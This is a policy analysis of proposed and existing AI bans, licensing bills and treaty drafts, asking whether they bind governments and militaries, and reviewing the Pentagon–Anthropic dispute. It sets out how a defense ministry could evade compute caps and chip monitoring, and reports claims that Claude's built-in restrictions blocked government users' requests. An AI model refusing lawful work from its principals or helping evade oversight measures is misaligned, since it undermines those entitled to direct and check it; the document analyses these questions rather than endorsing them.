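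The bill's early supporters do not look like a lobby for the large labs either. Cappelletti reports endorsements from current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Casar says some people in the industry oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

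### Does "person" include the government?

Reason describes the prohibition as a rule that "no person" may break. Sanders and Casar write "no person or entity" in their summary and include no exemption for the military or the intelligence services. Even so, the ban probably would not bind the government under American law.

The Dictionary Act defines "person" in federal statutes to include individuals, companies and various other associations, unless the context indicates otherwise. The list does not include governments, so courts presume that Congress does not mean the government when it writes "person".

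The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail, a small company, had a patent on a method of processing undeliverable mail and sued the Postal Service for using it without permission. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent under a 2011 law that let "a person" make such a request. The Court held by six votes to three that a federal agency was not a person under that law. The government pointed out that agencies could obtain patents and that other parts of patent law used "person" to include them. The majority found the use of the word too inconsistent to overcome the presumption.

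That case concerned a benefit the government wanted, while the Ban Act would impose a duty. *Nardone v. United States* (1937), which concerned a prohibition, is in some ways closer. Federal agents had tapped the telephones of suspected liquor smugglers, although a statute provided that "no person" could intercept and divulge such calls without the sender's permission. The Court held that the statute covered the agents. It reasoned that general words in a law against wrongdoing could bind the government, unless this would take away an established government power or produce an absurd result, such as applying a speed limit to a police officer chasing a criminal.

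A court could use *Nardone* to apply the Ban Act to the Defense Department. The sponsors want to prevent a catastrophe, and a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if the department built it. They also want the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, which would be awkward if the American government were building one.

The case for leaving the government out is stronger. National defense is clearly an established government power. Nobody can imprison an agency, and the corporate death penalty for an "entity" makes sense only for a company or a similar organization. The new department would also have to examine banned systems and supervise their destruction, which is hard to do without possessing any. When Congress wants to bind agencies, it can say so clearly, as in the Clean Air Act, which defines "person" to include federal agencies and their employees.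 Sanders and Casar compare their proposed prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the Atomic Energy Act defines "person" to include government agencies other than the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program.

Unless the bill defines "person" to include government agencies, its silence about them would probably exempt the Defense Department. The exemption would not cover private companies, which are still persons when the Pentagon pays them, so OpenAI or Anthropic could not rely on it to build a banned system under a defense contract. Contractors also run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. They might argue that the government's exemption covers them when they follow its orders, but this would be a risky defense for employees facing 20 years in prison.

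To be safe, the government would have to build the system with its own staff. It could easily afford the chips, since Heron's chips would cost roughly a thousandth of the annual US defense budget. Hiring several hundred people who know how to train frontier models would be harder. A ban that ended their work at private labs would make this easier, because many of them would be looking for jobs.

The presumption would be hard to test in court. The Justice Department, which brings federal prosecutions, would be unlikely to charge officials whose program the president had approved. A private citizen might never learn about a classified project, let alone show that it had harmed them personally, which courts require before hearing a lawsuit. Even after *Nardone*, President Roosevelt told his attorney general in 1940 that the Court could not have meant to cover "grave matters involving the defense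 of the nation", and authorized wiretaps in such cases.

The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by copying the Clean Air Act's definition. They would then need to exempt the inspectors, but could limit that exemption to testing and destruction. Officials could no longer claim that Congress had left them out, though a president might still disobey the law.

### The bills that rely on testing and approval

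*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would ban developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. If only release requires approval, a large lab could use a model internally for months before applying. The critics' charge therefore applies more to this act than to the Ban Act.

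The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer, focuses more on what happens before release. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could restrict a large lab's internal research without banning its existing products. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. Liability requires no license, but large firms can more easily afford insurance and survive a lawsuit. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for five consecutive training runs as long as Heron's.

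Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. She has since revised the July version, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. That version, introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, required independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its main duties did not apply to small developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that, under the draft behind that version, the government would license auditors instead of developers, and a developer would owe $1 million per violation. A law like this would place the heaviest duties on large firms, the opposite of what the critics predict.

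The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is older than the other bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit models to an Energy Department testing program before putting them on the market. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Heron only just exceeds.

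This is closer to compulsory testing than licensing. The developer must take part in the program, but a bad result would not by itself keep the model off the market. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a year, about a third of the price of Heron's chips. A startup could not survive that fine, but a large lab might be tempted to pay it.

The table compares the five proposals. A dash marks a point that is not established.

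| | Ban Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act covered | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying banned systems; developing advanced AI during the pause | Release | Development and release | Conduct of frontier developers | Deployment in commerce |
| Threshold | Listed traits for the ban; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Advanced models | Advanced models | Large frontier developers in the July version | 10²⁶ operations |
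| Who grants permission | Nobody for banned systems; the AI department for advanced ones | Commerce regulator | Commerce regulator can block models | Commerce regulator can block models | Nobody; developers must join Energy Department testing |
| Government use | No exemption in the sponsors' summary; "person" probably leaves agencies out | — | — | — | "Person" probably leaves agencies out |
| Research and internal use | Illegal with a banned system; no research exemption in the sponsors' summary | Approval needed only for release | Evaluators inside companies; possible limits on capability growth | — | No bar on use inside the lab |
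| Existing models | Illegal to possess if they have a listed trait | — | — | — | — |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | — | Liability for harm to third parties | $1 million per violation in the June draft | At least $1 million a day |

All five proposals would let some officials closely examine privately developed models, including unreleased ones in at least some cases. Examiners need this access, but it is also valuable to the rest of the government. A model that finds security flaws for a tester could also find them for an intelligence agency. The problem is clearest in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the Energy Department, which would examine the models, also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A law could forbid examiners to share a model with other officials or use it for anything except testing. Without such a rule, the government could gain early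 use of private frontier models without building any itself.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's testing program would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human oversight, according to congress.wiki. The program would also develop options for the most extreme cases, "including potential nationalization", according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Under nationalization, the government would take over the companies or their most powerful systems.

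Under the bill, officials would only prepare the option of nationalization, and Congress would presumably have to pass another law to use it. But a government that nationalized frontier AI and banned private competitors would be the only party legally allowed to build it. Large firms would lose their freedom along with startups and private users. The critics would be right that a ban benefits somebody, but the beneficiary would be the government rather than the large firms. The Ban Act's sponsors want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it finds, which is the safer policy if they can make the government follow it too.

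## What would proposed AI treaties let governments keep?

A national ban on AI can exempt the government, either deliberately or because the law applies to a "person" and that word may not cover the government. A treaty makes this harder because governments make the promise, but a government can still agree to stop its companies without agreeing to stop its army. No treaty against advanced AI exists yet, so the best guide to what one might allow is the proposals that researchers and campaigners have published.

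Four of these proposals differ over who could keep building the most powerful systems. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set a high cap that nobody may exceed. ControlAI would let companies exceed its limit with a license from a national regulator. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a much lower cap, but it would let states keep their chips and train smaller models, subject to inspection by rival states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would reserve powerful AI for one international laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.

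Suppose a country has accepted the rules, but its defense ministry plans to train a model slightly above the limit in a classified data center. How firmly each proposal would bind the country depends on who would find out and what they could do about it.

| | Aguirre's cap | ControlAI's regulators | MIRI draft | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may exceed the limit | Nobody | Licensed companies | Nobody without a special exception | The consortium |
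| Training limit | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP without a license | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²⁴ FLOP (suggested) |
| Chips needed to exceed it in 100 days | About 290,000 | About 2,900 | About 290 | About 290 |
| Rule on holding chips | Remote permission for clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second | License above 10¹⁷ operations a second | More than 16 H100s only at declared sites | Possible directory of AI chips |
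| Who may run large data centers | Operators whose chips meet the hardware rules | Licensed operators | Public or private owners in member states, under inspection | Cloud providers that block large training runs |
| Existing models | May run if they are within the caps | Regulator can shut them down | May stay in use | — |
| Military programs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered, with lighter monitoring of sensitive sites | Not mentioned |
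| Who grants exceptions | International agency and member states, by raising the cap for everyone | National regulator | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | — |
| Response to violations | Chips lose permission to run | Loss of license, deletion of the system, prosecution | Sanctions, sabotage, military strikes | Export controls on chips |

The strictest limits are the easiest for a government to break in secret. To exceed Aguirre's cap, the ministry would need about $9 billion worth of chips and 290 megawatts of power, which would be hard to hide from satellites. It could exceed the limit in the MIRI draft with $9 million worth of chips in the basement of an office building. The chip numbers use the earlier estimate for a modern chip.

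### Nobody, above a high cap

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how the cap might start. The US government would ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The government could lift this pause if other countries refused to follow. The request would go to companies, so it wouldn't cover the military. But the main essay also calls for agreements between governments "to stop themselves", so Aguirre presumably means the cap to cover their militaries too.

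The proposal relies mainly on chips for enforcement. A cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s at full speed, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. At first, operators would report their computing to a national agency. Later, the chips would also report directly to an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

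If this worked, the agency could catch the ministry without entering the building. It would see the ministry's total computing grow. The chips would soon stop if the governor withheld permission or the ministry cut the connection. Aguirre expects such controls to prevent cheating "even" by countries. A military might find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because the agency would receive only data about chip use, not the model or its training data.

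The controls would be much weaker against a country that makes its own chips. The US government could order a batch without the controls from an American designer, and China has a growing chip industry of its own. Aguirre would add the first controls to existing chips through software updates, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners can choose not to install them, and that a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Until better chips replaced the old ones, other countries would have to look for the 290,000 chips in the usual ways, which should be enough to find a site of that size.

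Aguirre would deny advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, but he doesn't describe penalties for a member that cheats. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems, with personal liability for executives in serious cases. Such liability would deter a company more than a ministry, since governments can often claim immunity from lawsuits.

However, the ministry may not need to cheat, because training Heron would take only about an eighth of the compute that the cap allows. Even in the strictest tier below the cap, the ministry would need only a national authority's approval of its safety and security plan before training, so the government would be approving its own project. The proposal has no military exemption, but it would let a military train a model with more than 100 times the compute that the MIRI draft permits.

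A second cap would limit a running AI system to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s at full speed, so it would hardly affect ordinary use. Nobody could deploy a model that exceeded either cap, and Aguirre makes no exception for models trained earlier. The international agency and the member states could raise the caps if they decided it was safe, but they would have to raise them for everyone.

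### Companies with a license

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks countries to adopt bans and licensing at home first, and then build enough support for a treaty. Until a treaty exists, a foreign government with suspicions about the ministry would have no right to inspect anything.

The country's own regulator would not be much better placed. ControlAI wants to turn the existing AI safety institutes into regulators, with a board that could order the shutdown of any model or application. Its licensing rules do not mention the military, but read literally they would cover the ministry's data center, because 2,900 chips are far above the limit for a compute license. The regulator would, however, be asking another part of its own government to open a classified site. If the ministry refused, the dispute would go to the president or prime minister, who might well have approved the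 project. In that case, the regulator's power to delete a system or prosecute its developers would be of little use.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the United Kingdom, is much tougher on the government. British courts presume that a law does not bind the Crown, meaning the state, unless the law says so or clearly implies it. The bill expressly binds the Crown, both in its ban on superintelligence and in its rules on the steps leading to it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills from individual members very rarely become law.

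The bill sets no compute limit and offers no license. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would also ban work designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills", including breaking into computer systems and designing weapons without meaningful human direction. A defense ministry or a spy agency would particularly want these abilities. An agency could still train a model to help its human hackers, but training one to hack on its own would be a crime.

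Individuals could face up to life in prison, and anyone who knowingly took part would also be guilty. Soldiers and civil servants would therefore have a strong reason to refuse an order to build a banned system. After a conviction, the court would have to order the model destroyed unless investigators needed it as evidence, so the government could not confiscate a company's superintelligence and keep it.

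The ministry's project would be plainly illegal under the bill, but the bill is weak on detection, and the people best able to stop the project would mostly be colleagues of those who ordered it. A government minister would decide which owners and suppliers of computing to register, giving priority to those with a large national share, and might sit in cabinet with the defense secretary. Staff who exposed a classified program could also be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act.

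### States that inspect each other

Scher and colleagues would have each member state agree not to exceed the limit itself and not to let anyone in its territory do so. They think a superintelligence would endanger everyone regardless of who built it, and they doubt that the United States or China would stop without proof that the other had stopped too. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls for treaties that bar governments from building superintelligence.

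States would keep a lot under the draft treaty. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors could monitor them. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips to a larger site but could use them remotely. A defense ministry could keep using existing models to analyze intelligence or plan operations, since the draft doesn't limit armies to peaceful uses. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models already exceeded the limit.

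The ministry could also train new models below the cap, but for any run above 10²² FLOP, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. For these runs, the ministry would also have to disclose its training code, give supervised access to its data, and provide a copy of the finished model if the treaty's technical body asked for one. Neither military seems likely to accept these conditions, which for the Pentagon would mean giving a Chinese official a veto over a classified project.

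The draft makes some allowance for secrecy in how chips are monitored. Sensitive data centers could have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. Scher and colleagues concede that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other members may think special treatment unfair. The rules for approving a training run contain no similar allowance.

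If the ministry chose to hide its 290 chips, it would have to hide them from several groups of people:

- Chip suppliers would have sales records. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought their chips through traceable channels.
- Employees could report the project. The treaty would cancel their confidentiality agreements for this purpose, and other members would have to offer them and their families asylum.
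- Foreign intelligence services would be looking for such projects, and members would promise not to obstruct their satellites and other remote surveillance.

The ministry might still finish first. The treaty would give members 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, but the proposal expects authorities to need two years to find the smallest of these. It also assumes chips run more than twice as fast as in the estimate above. At that speed, 100 H100s would pass the limit in 117 days.

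If other countries did find out, their options would depend on whose ministry it was. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. If those two countries suspected a smaller one, they could jointly order an inspection, and it would have to open the site within 24 hours. They could then make it give up its AI chips, or call for sanctions. The ministry could not defend itself by saying its model was only for logistics, because under the treaty any unauthorized run above the limit is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence.

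Because the council acts only by consensus, the United States could block the inspection if the ministry was American, and China could do so if it was Chinese. A formal finding of a violation by either country would presumably need consensus too. Another member could ask for an explanation, but the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. According to Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s could pass the limit in about 28 hours. Heron would take the same chips about 140 days at that speed, so there would be more time to stop a very large violation than a small one.

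As a last resort, a single member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the site without asking the council first. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues want this threat in the text because they think it would deter cheating. It might well deter a small country, but it is far less convincing between nuclear powers. China would have to believe that the United States would accept an attack on one of its own military sites because a treaty allowed it.

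The United States and China could also agree to relax the rules for themselves. The head of the technical body could permit training runs above the limit for activities considered safe. The draft's examples are civilian, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but the list is open-ended. The council appoints the head and can dismiss them, and either country can veto an exception. The council can also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. If both countries wanted their defense ministries to train larger models, no other country could stop them under the treaty.

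Smaller members would not have this option. They could leave with a year's notice, but only after surrendering or disabling their large clusters, and other countries could still attack them if they then tried to build superintelligence.

### One joint laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues would prohibit everyone except the consortium from training models above the limit. This is a licensed ban with a single license, and nobody else could apply for it because the treaty would name the holder in advance. Like a ten-person startup, a company such as OpenAI would be fully excluded. Its researchers could apply to join the laboratory, but non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work elsewhere after they left.

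A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), calls the consortium "the world's only artificial general intelligence project" and describes its closed facilities, isolated network and security clearances. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Companies could keep developing narrower systems below the limit, with national oversight of the larger ones.

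All countries could join and share the benefits, which would probably begin with scientific results such as new medical treatments, but they would not all have equal access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require broad membership in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced work. Whoever chose the staff and granted the clearances would therefore decide which countries learned how to build the most powerful systems. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

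The defense ministry's project would be illegal under this plan, which bans all advanced development outside the consortium. But the main enforcement method, having member states order cloud providers to block training runs above the limit, wouldn't stop a ministry that uses its own data center. Hausenloy and colleagues also want members to verify one another's enforcement, possibly with inspections like those for nuclear sites, but they leave open the legal rules and the question of military programs.

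The penalty might not help either. Other members could stop selling AI chips to a country that broke the rules, which would hurt a country that imports its chips and wants to keep expanding. But the ministry would already have the 290 chips it needed, and losing imports would do less harm to a country with its own chip industry.

The ministry could also try to steal the laboratory's model, perhaps by recruiting a citizen of its country who works there. This might be easier than training a rival model, and the limit on training would not apply. The ministry would need very few chips to run the stolen model, as with a stolen copy of Heron.

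## Do the AI bans already in force bind governments?

No law in force bans the development of frontier AI, so existing law can't show who would be allowed to build a model like Heron. But some laws already ban particular uses of AI, and governments wrote them knowing that their own police, soldiers and spies might want to use AI in those ways.

The European Union has the longest list of AI bans. One of the bans in its AI Act is on social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and then treating them badly in unrelated situations. This ban covers both public authorities and companies, and neither can get a license. The act's first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. However, some activities are excluded from the whole act, most importantly the state's security work.

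### Military and intelligence uses

Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It depends on the system's purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity". If a company built a version of Heron solely for an army, the act would bind neither the company nor the army. The exemption that the US Ban Act's silence would probably create is narrower, because contractors could still be prosecuted.

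EU lawmakers had limited room to apply the AI Act to military uses, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member countries. *Recital 24* of the act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives this as one justification for excluding those uses. It also notes that international law governs armies.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if an army lends its system to the police, the act applies to the police's use. Vogiatzoglou adds in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU law can also apply when a government makes private companies carry out its security measures, for instance by ordering phone companies to hand over data. But governments largely decide what counts as national security. An interior ministry could call its search for an extremist a security operation rather than a police matter, and argue that none of the act's limits on the police applied.

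The act also has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models built and used only for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions don't cover everything a lab does internally, because putting a system into service includes a company's own first use of it for its intended purpose. The research exclusions benefit small developers as much as large ones. INNOQ's *Article 2* also lists an exclusion for personal, non-professional use, so the act places hardly any duties on a hobbyist who runs a model at home.

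### A police search under the EU's biometric ban

The security exclusion does not cover police investigating ordinary crime, and one of the bans is aimed at them. They may not use "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, which usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In June 2023, the European Parliament supported a full ban on such surveillance. Its agreement with national governments that December added exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*.

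The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the three exceptions narrow. Police may use the technology when it is strictly necessary for:

- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or drug trafficking, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

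Suppose a man abducts a nine-year-old girl, and the police want to search for her face at three railway stations for two days. They can rely on an exception to the ban only if their country has already passed a law that allows such searches. They must also have assessed how the system affects fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database.

Under *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a judge or an independent authority must then authorize each use, and the decision is binding. The request would have to identify the girl, the three stations and the two days, because the permission covers only a limited place, period and set of people. The text Prighter reproduces requires the police to weigh the harm they expect from not searching against the effect on everyone else's rights. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, so they couldn't add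 a list of shoplifters while the cameras were running.

In an urgent case, such as a child abduction, the police may start using the system at once and register it later, but they must ask for authorization within 24 hours, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. If the judge refuses, they have to stop immediately and delete the data and results.

If 200,000 people pass through the stations and the system wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will produce 20 false alerts. The police may not arrest someone, or take any other decision that harms them legally, based on a match alone. Afterwards, they must report the search to the national authorities for data protection and AI. The search is still a considerable intrusion, since the cameras scan 200,000 people to find one, but the police have to justify it to somebody outside the force. Few of the government exemptions in proposed AI bans have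 comparable conditions.

The police face looser rules if they can wait. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) points out that the act treats live identification differently from searches of recorded footage. A delay of a few minutes doesn't make a live search retrospective, but the police could save the recordings and search them the next day. The act classes systems that search recordings as high-risk instead of banning them, and it generally requires authorization to use them to find a suspect. That requirement will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Until then, only data protection law and national rules limit how the police use these systems.

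Some police forces in the EU don't have to follow the ban on live searches. Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on police work, and Ireland has a partial one.

The EU has restricted live identification more tightly for the state than for private firms. Its ban applies to companies only when they are acting for the police. A supermarket that scanned its customers' faces would have to comply with data protection law instead. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the bans on sorting people by biometric traits and on assessing whether individuals will commit crimes also cover law enforcement. The ban on biometric sorting applies to private companies as well.

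The EU AI Act may punish public bodies less severely than companies. A company that breaks one of the act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is whichever is lower, so a startup with €1 million in revenue would pay at most €70,000. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, and could exempt them from fines entirely.

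### Does any public body escape the nudification ban?

A new ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nudes, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Nobody may sell or use a system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers material showing the sexual abuse of children. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called it an "outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

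That is a fair description for most of the market. No company of any size can get a license for such an app. Developers may keep selling general image models, but if a model could foreseeably make such pictures, they need reasonable safeguards to prevent it. Large firms will find it easier to build filters and respond to abuse, although the regulation takes account of how a developer releases its model, including as open source. The regulation also lets developers build the underlying technical ability, since the ban starts when they market the system or put it to use.

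The regulation does exempt some public bodies. Authorities may generate child abuse material to investigate or prosecute crime if national law gives them a defense. An undercover officer might need such images to get into a closed forum. The same defense can cover people who test a system's safeguards, even if they are not officials.

Police have no similar exception for making fake nudes of adults. Medical staff at both public and private hospitals may use AI to produce nude images for diagnosis or treatment when a patient cannot consent.

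Intelligence services have a wider exemption. The regulation amended other parts of Article 2 but did not change the national security exclusion. A spy agency that made a fake nude of a foreign official to blackmail him would not break the AI Act if it used the system exclusively for national security, though it might well break other laws. Lawmakers probably didn't have this case in mind, but it shows how a general exclusion can weaken a ban that contains no such exception.

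The AI Act's ban on use also doesn't cover private users. It applies to "deployers", and the act's definition of that term excludes people who use a system for purely personal purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbor at home could still be prosecuted under criminal law, and he should find it harder to get the app.

### A treaty that is stricter with governments than with companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people build or use AI. It doesn't ban any AI system, but these countries must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

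The convention binds public authorities more directly than most private firms, which is almost the reverse of what critics of AI bans expect. Its obligations apply directly to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each country can apply the same obligations or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". During the negotiations, the United States was among the countries that wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector. A welfare office that used AI to reject claims would have to comply, while a bank that used the same system to reject loans might face only the measures its government thought appropriate.

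The convention is much weaker for security agencies. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The convention doesn't cover national defense. It also doesn't cover research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

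So the convention binds a welfare office more tightly than a bank, and an army not at all.

### China's rules for services offered to the public

China regulates generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, mainly through interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent content that the government forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which include most public chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, so in practice they need something much like a license to release them.

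The measures expressly exclude companies, research institutes, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A large Chinese lab, or a startup with enough chips, could therefore train Heron and use it to write code without going through this process. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it at home would not be providing a public service either.

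The army and the police aren't on the list of excluded organizations, but they hardly need to be, because the measures apply only to services offered to the public. An intelligence service that analyzes intercepted messages with a chatbot isn't covered, but a city government that offered residents a chatbot would be, since the measures make no exception for it.

Later rules have not closed this gap. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but the requirement applies to online service providers that earlier regulations, including the 2023 measures, already cover. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI ethics and risk monitoring only in general terms.

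The Chinese approach fits the government's main concern, which is what the public can read and say. Like any rule that applies only once a system is released, it would be a poor model for a ban meant to prevent dangerous AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The laws above are rules that governments chose for themselves. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a private company tried to set limits through a contract. Those limits weren't a ban, but the government's reaction is evidence of how it might treat limits it didn't choose.

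American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. While these two limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

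In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on the remaining two, which covered autonomous killing and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The surveillance objection matters for any AI ban that exempts the military, because "all lawful uses" includes anything the law doesn't forbid the military to do.

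Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

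Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March and was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

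The government's main reason was that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic had been hostile in the press and wanted "an approval role" in operations. He later explained that the company had suggested in one meeting that the Pentagon could call it for permission when it needed an exception. A commander in combat would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

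Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had used two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions within a month.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, with "ample support" |
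| Why did the government act? | To punish the company for criticizing it | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California court focused most on whether the government believed its own explanation. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government had stopped relying on its claim about secret access. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was still trying to adopt Mythos in May while defending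 the designation in court.

The appeals court gave more weight to the risk that Claude itself could fail the military. It found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance such risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

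On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

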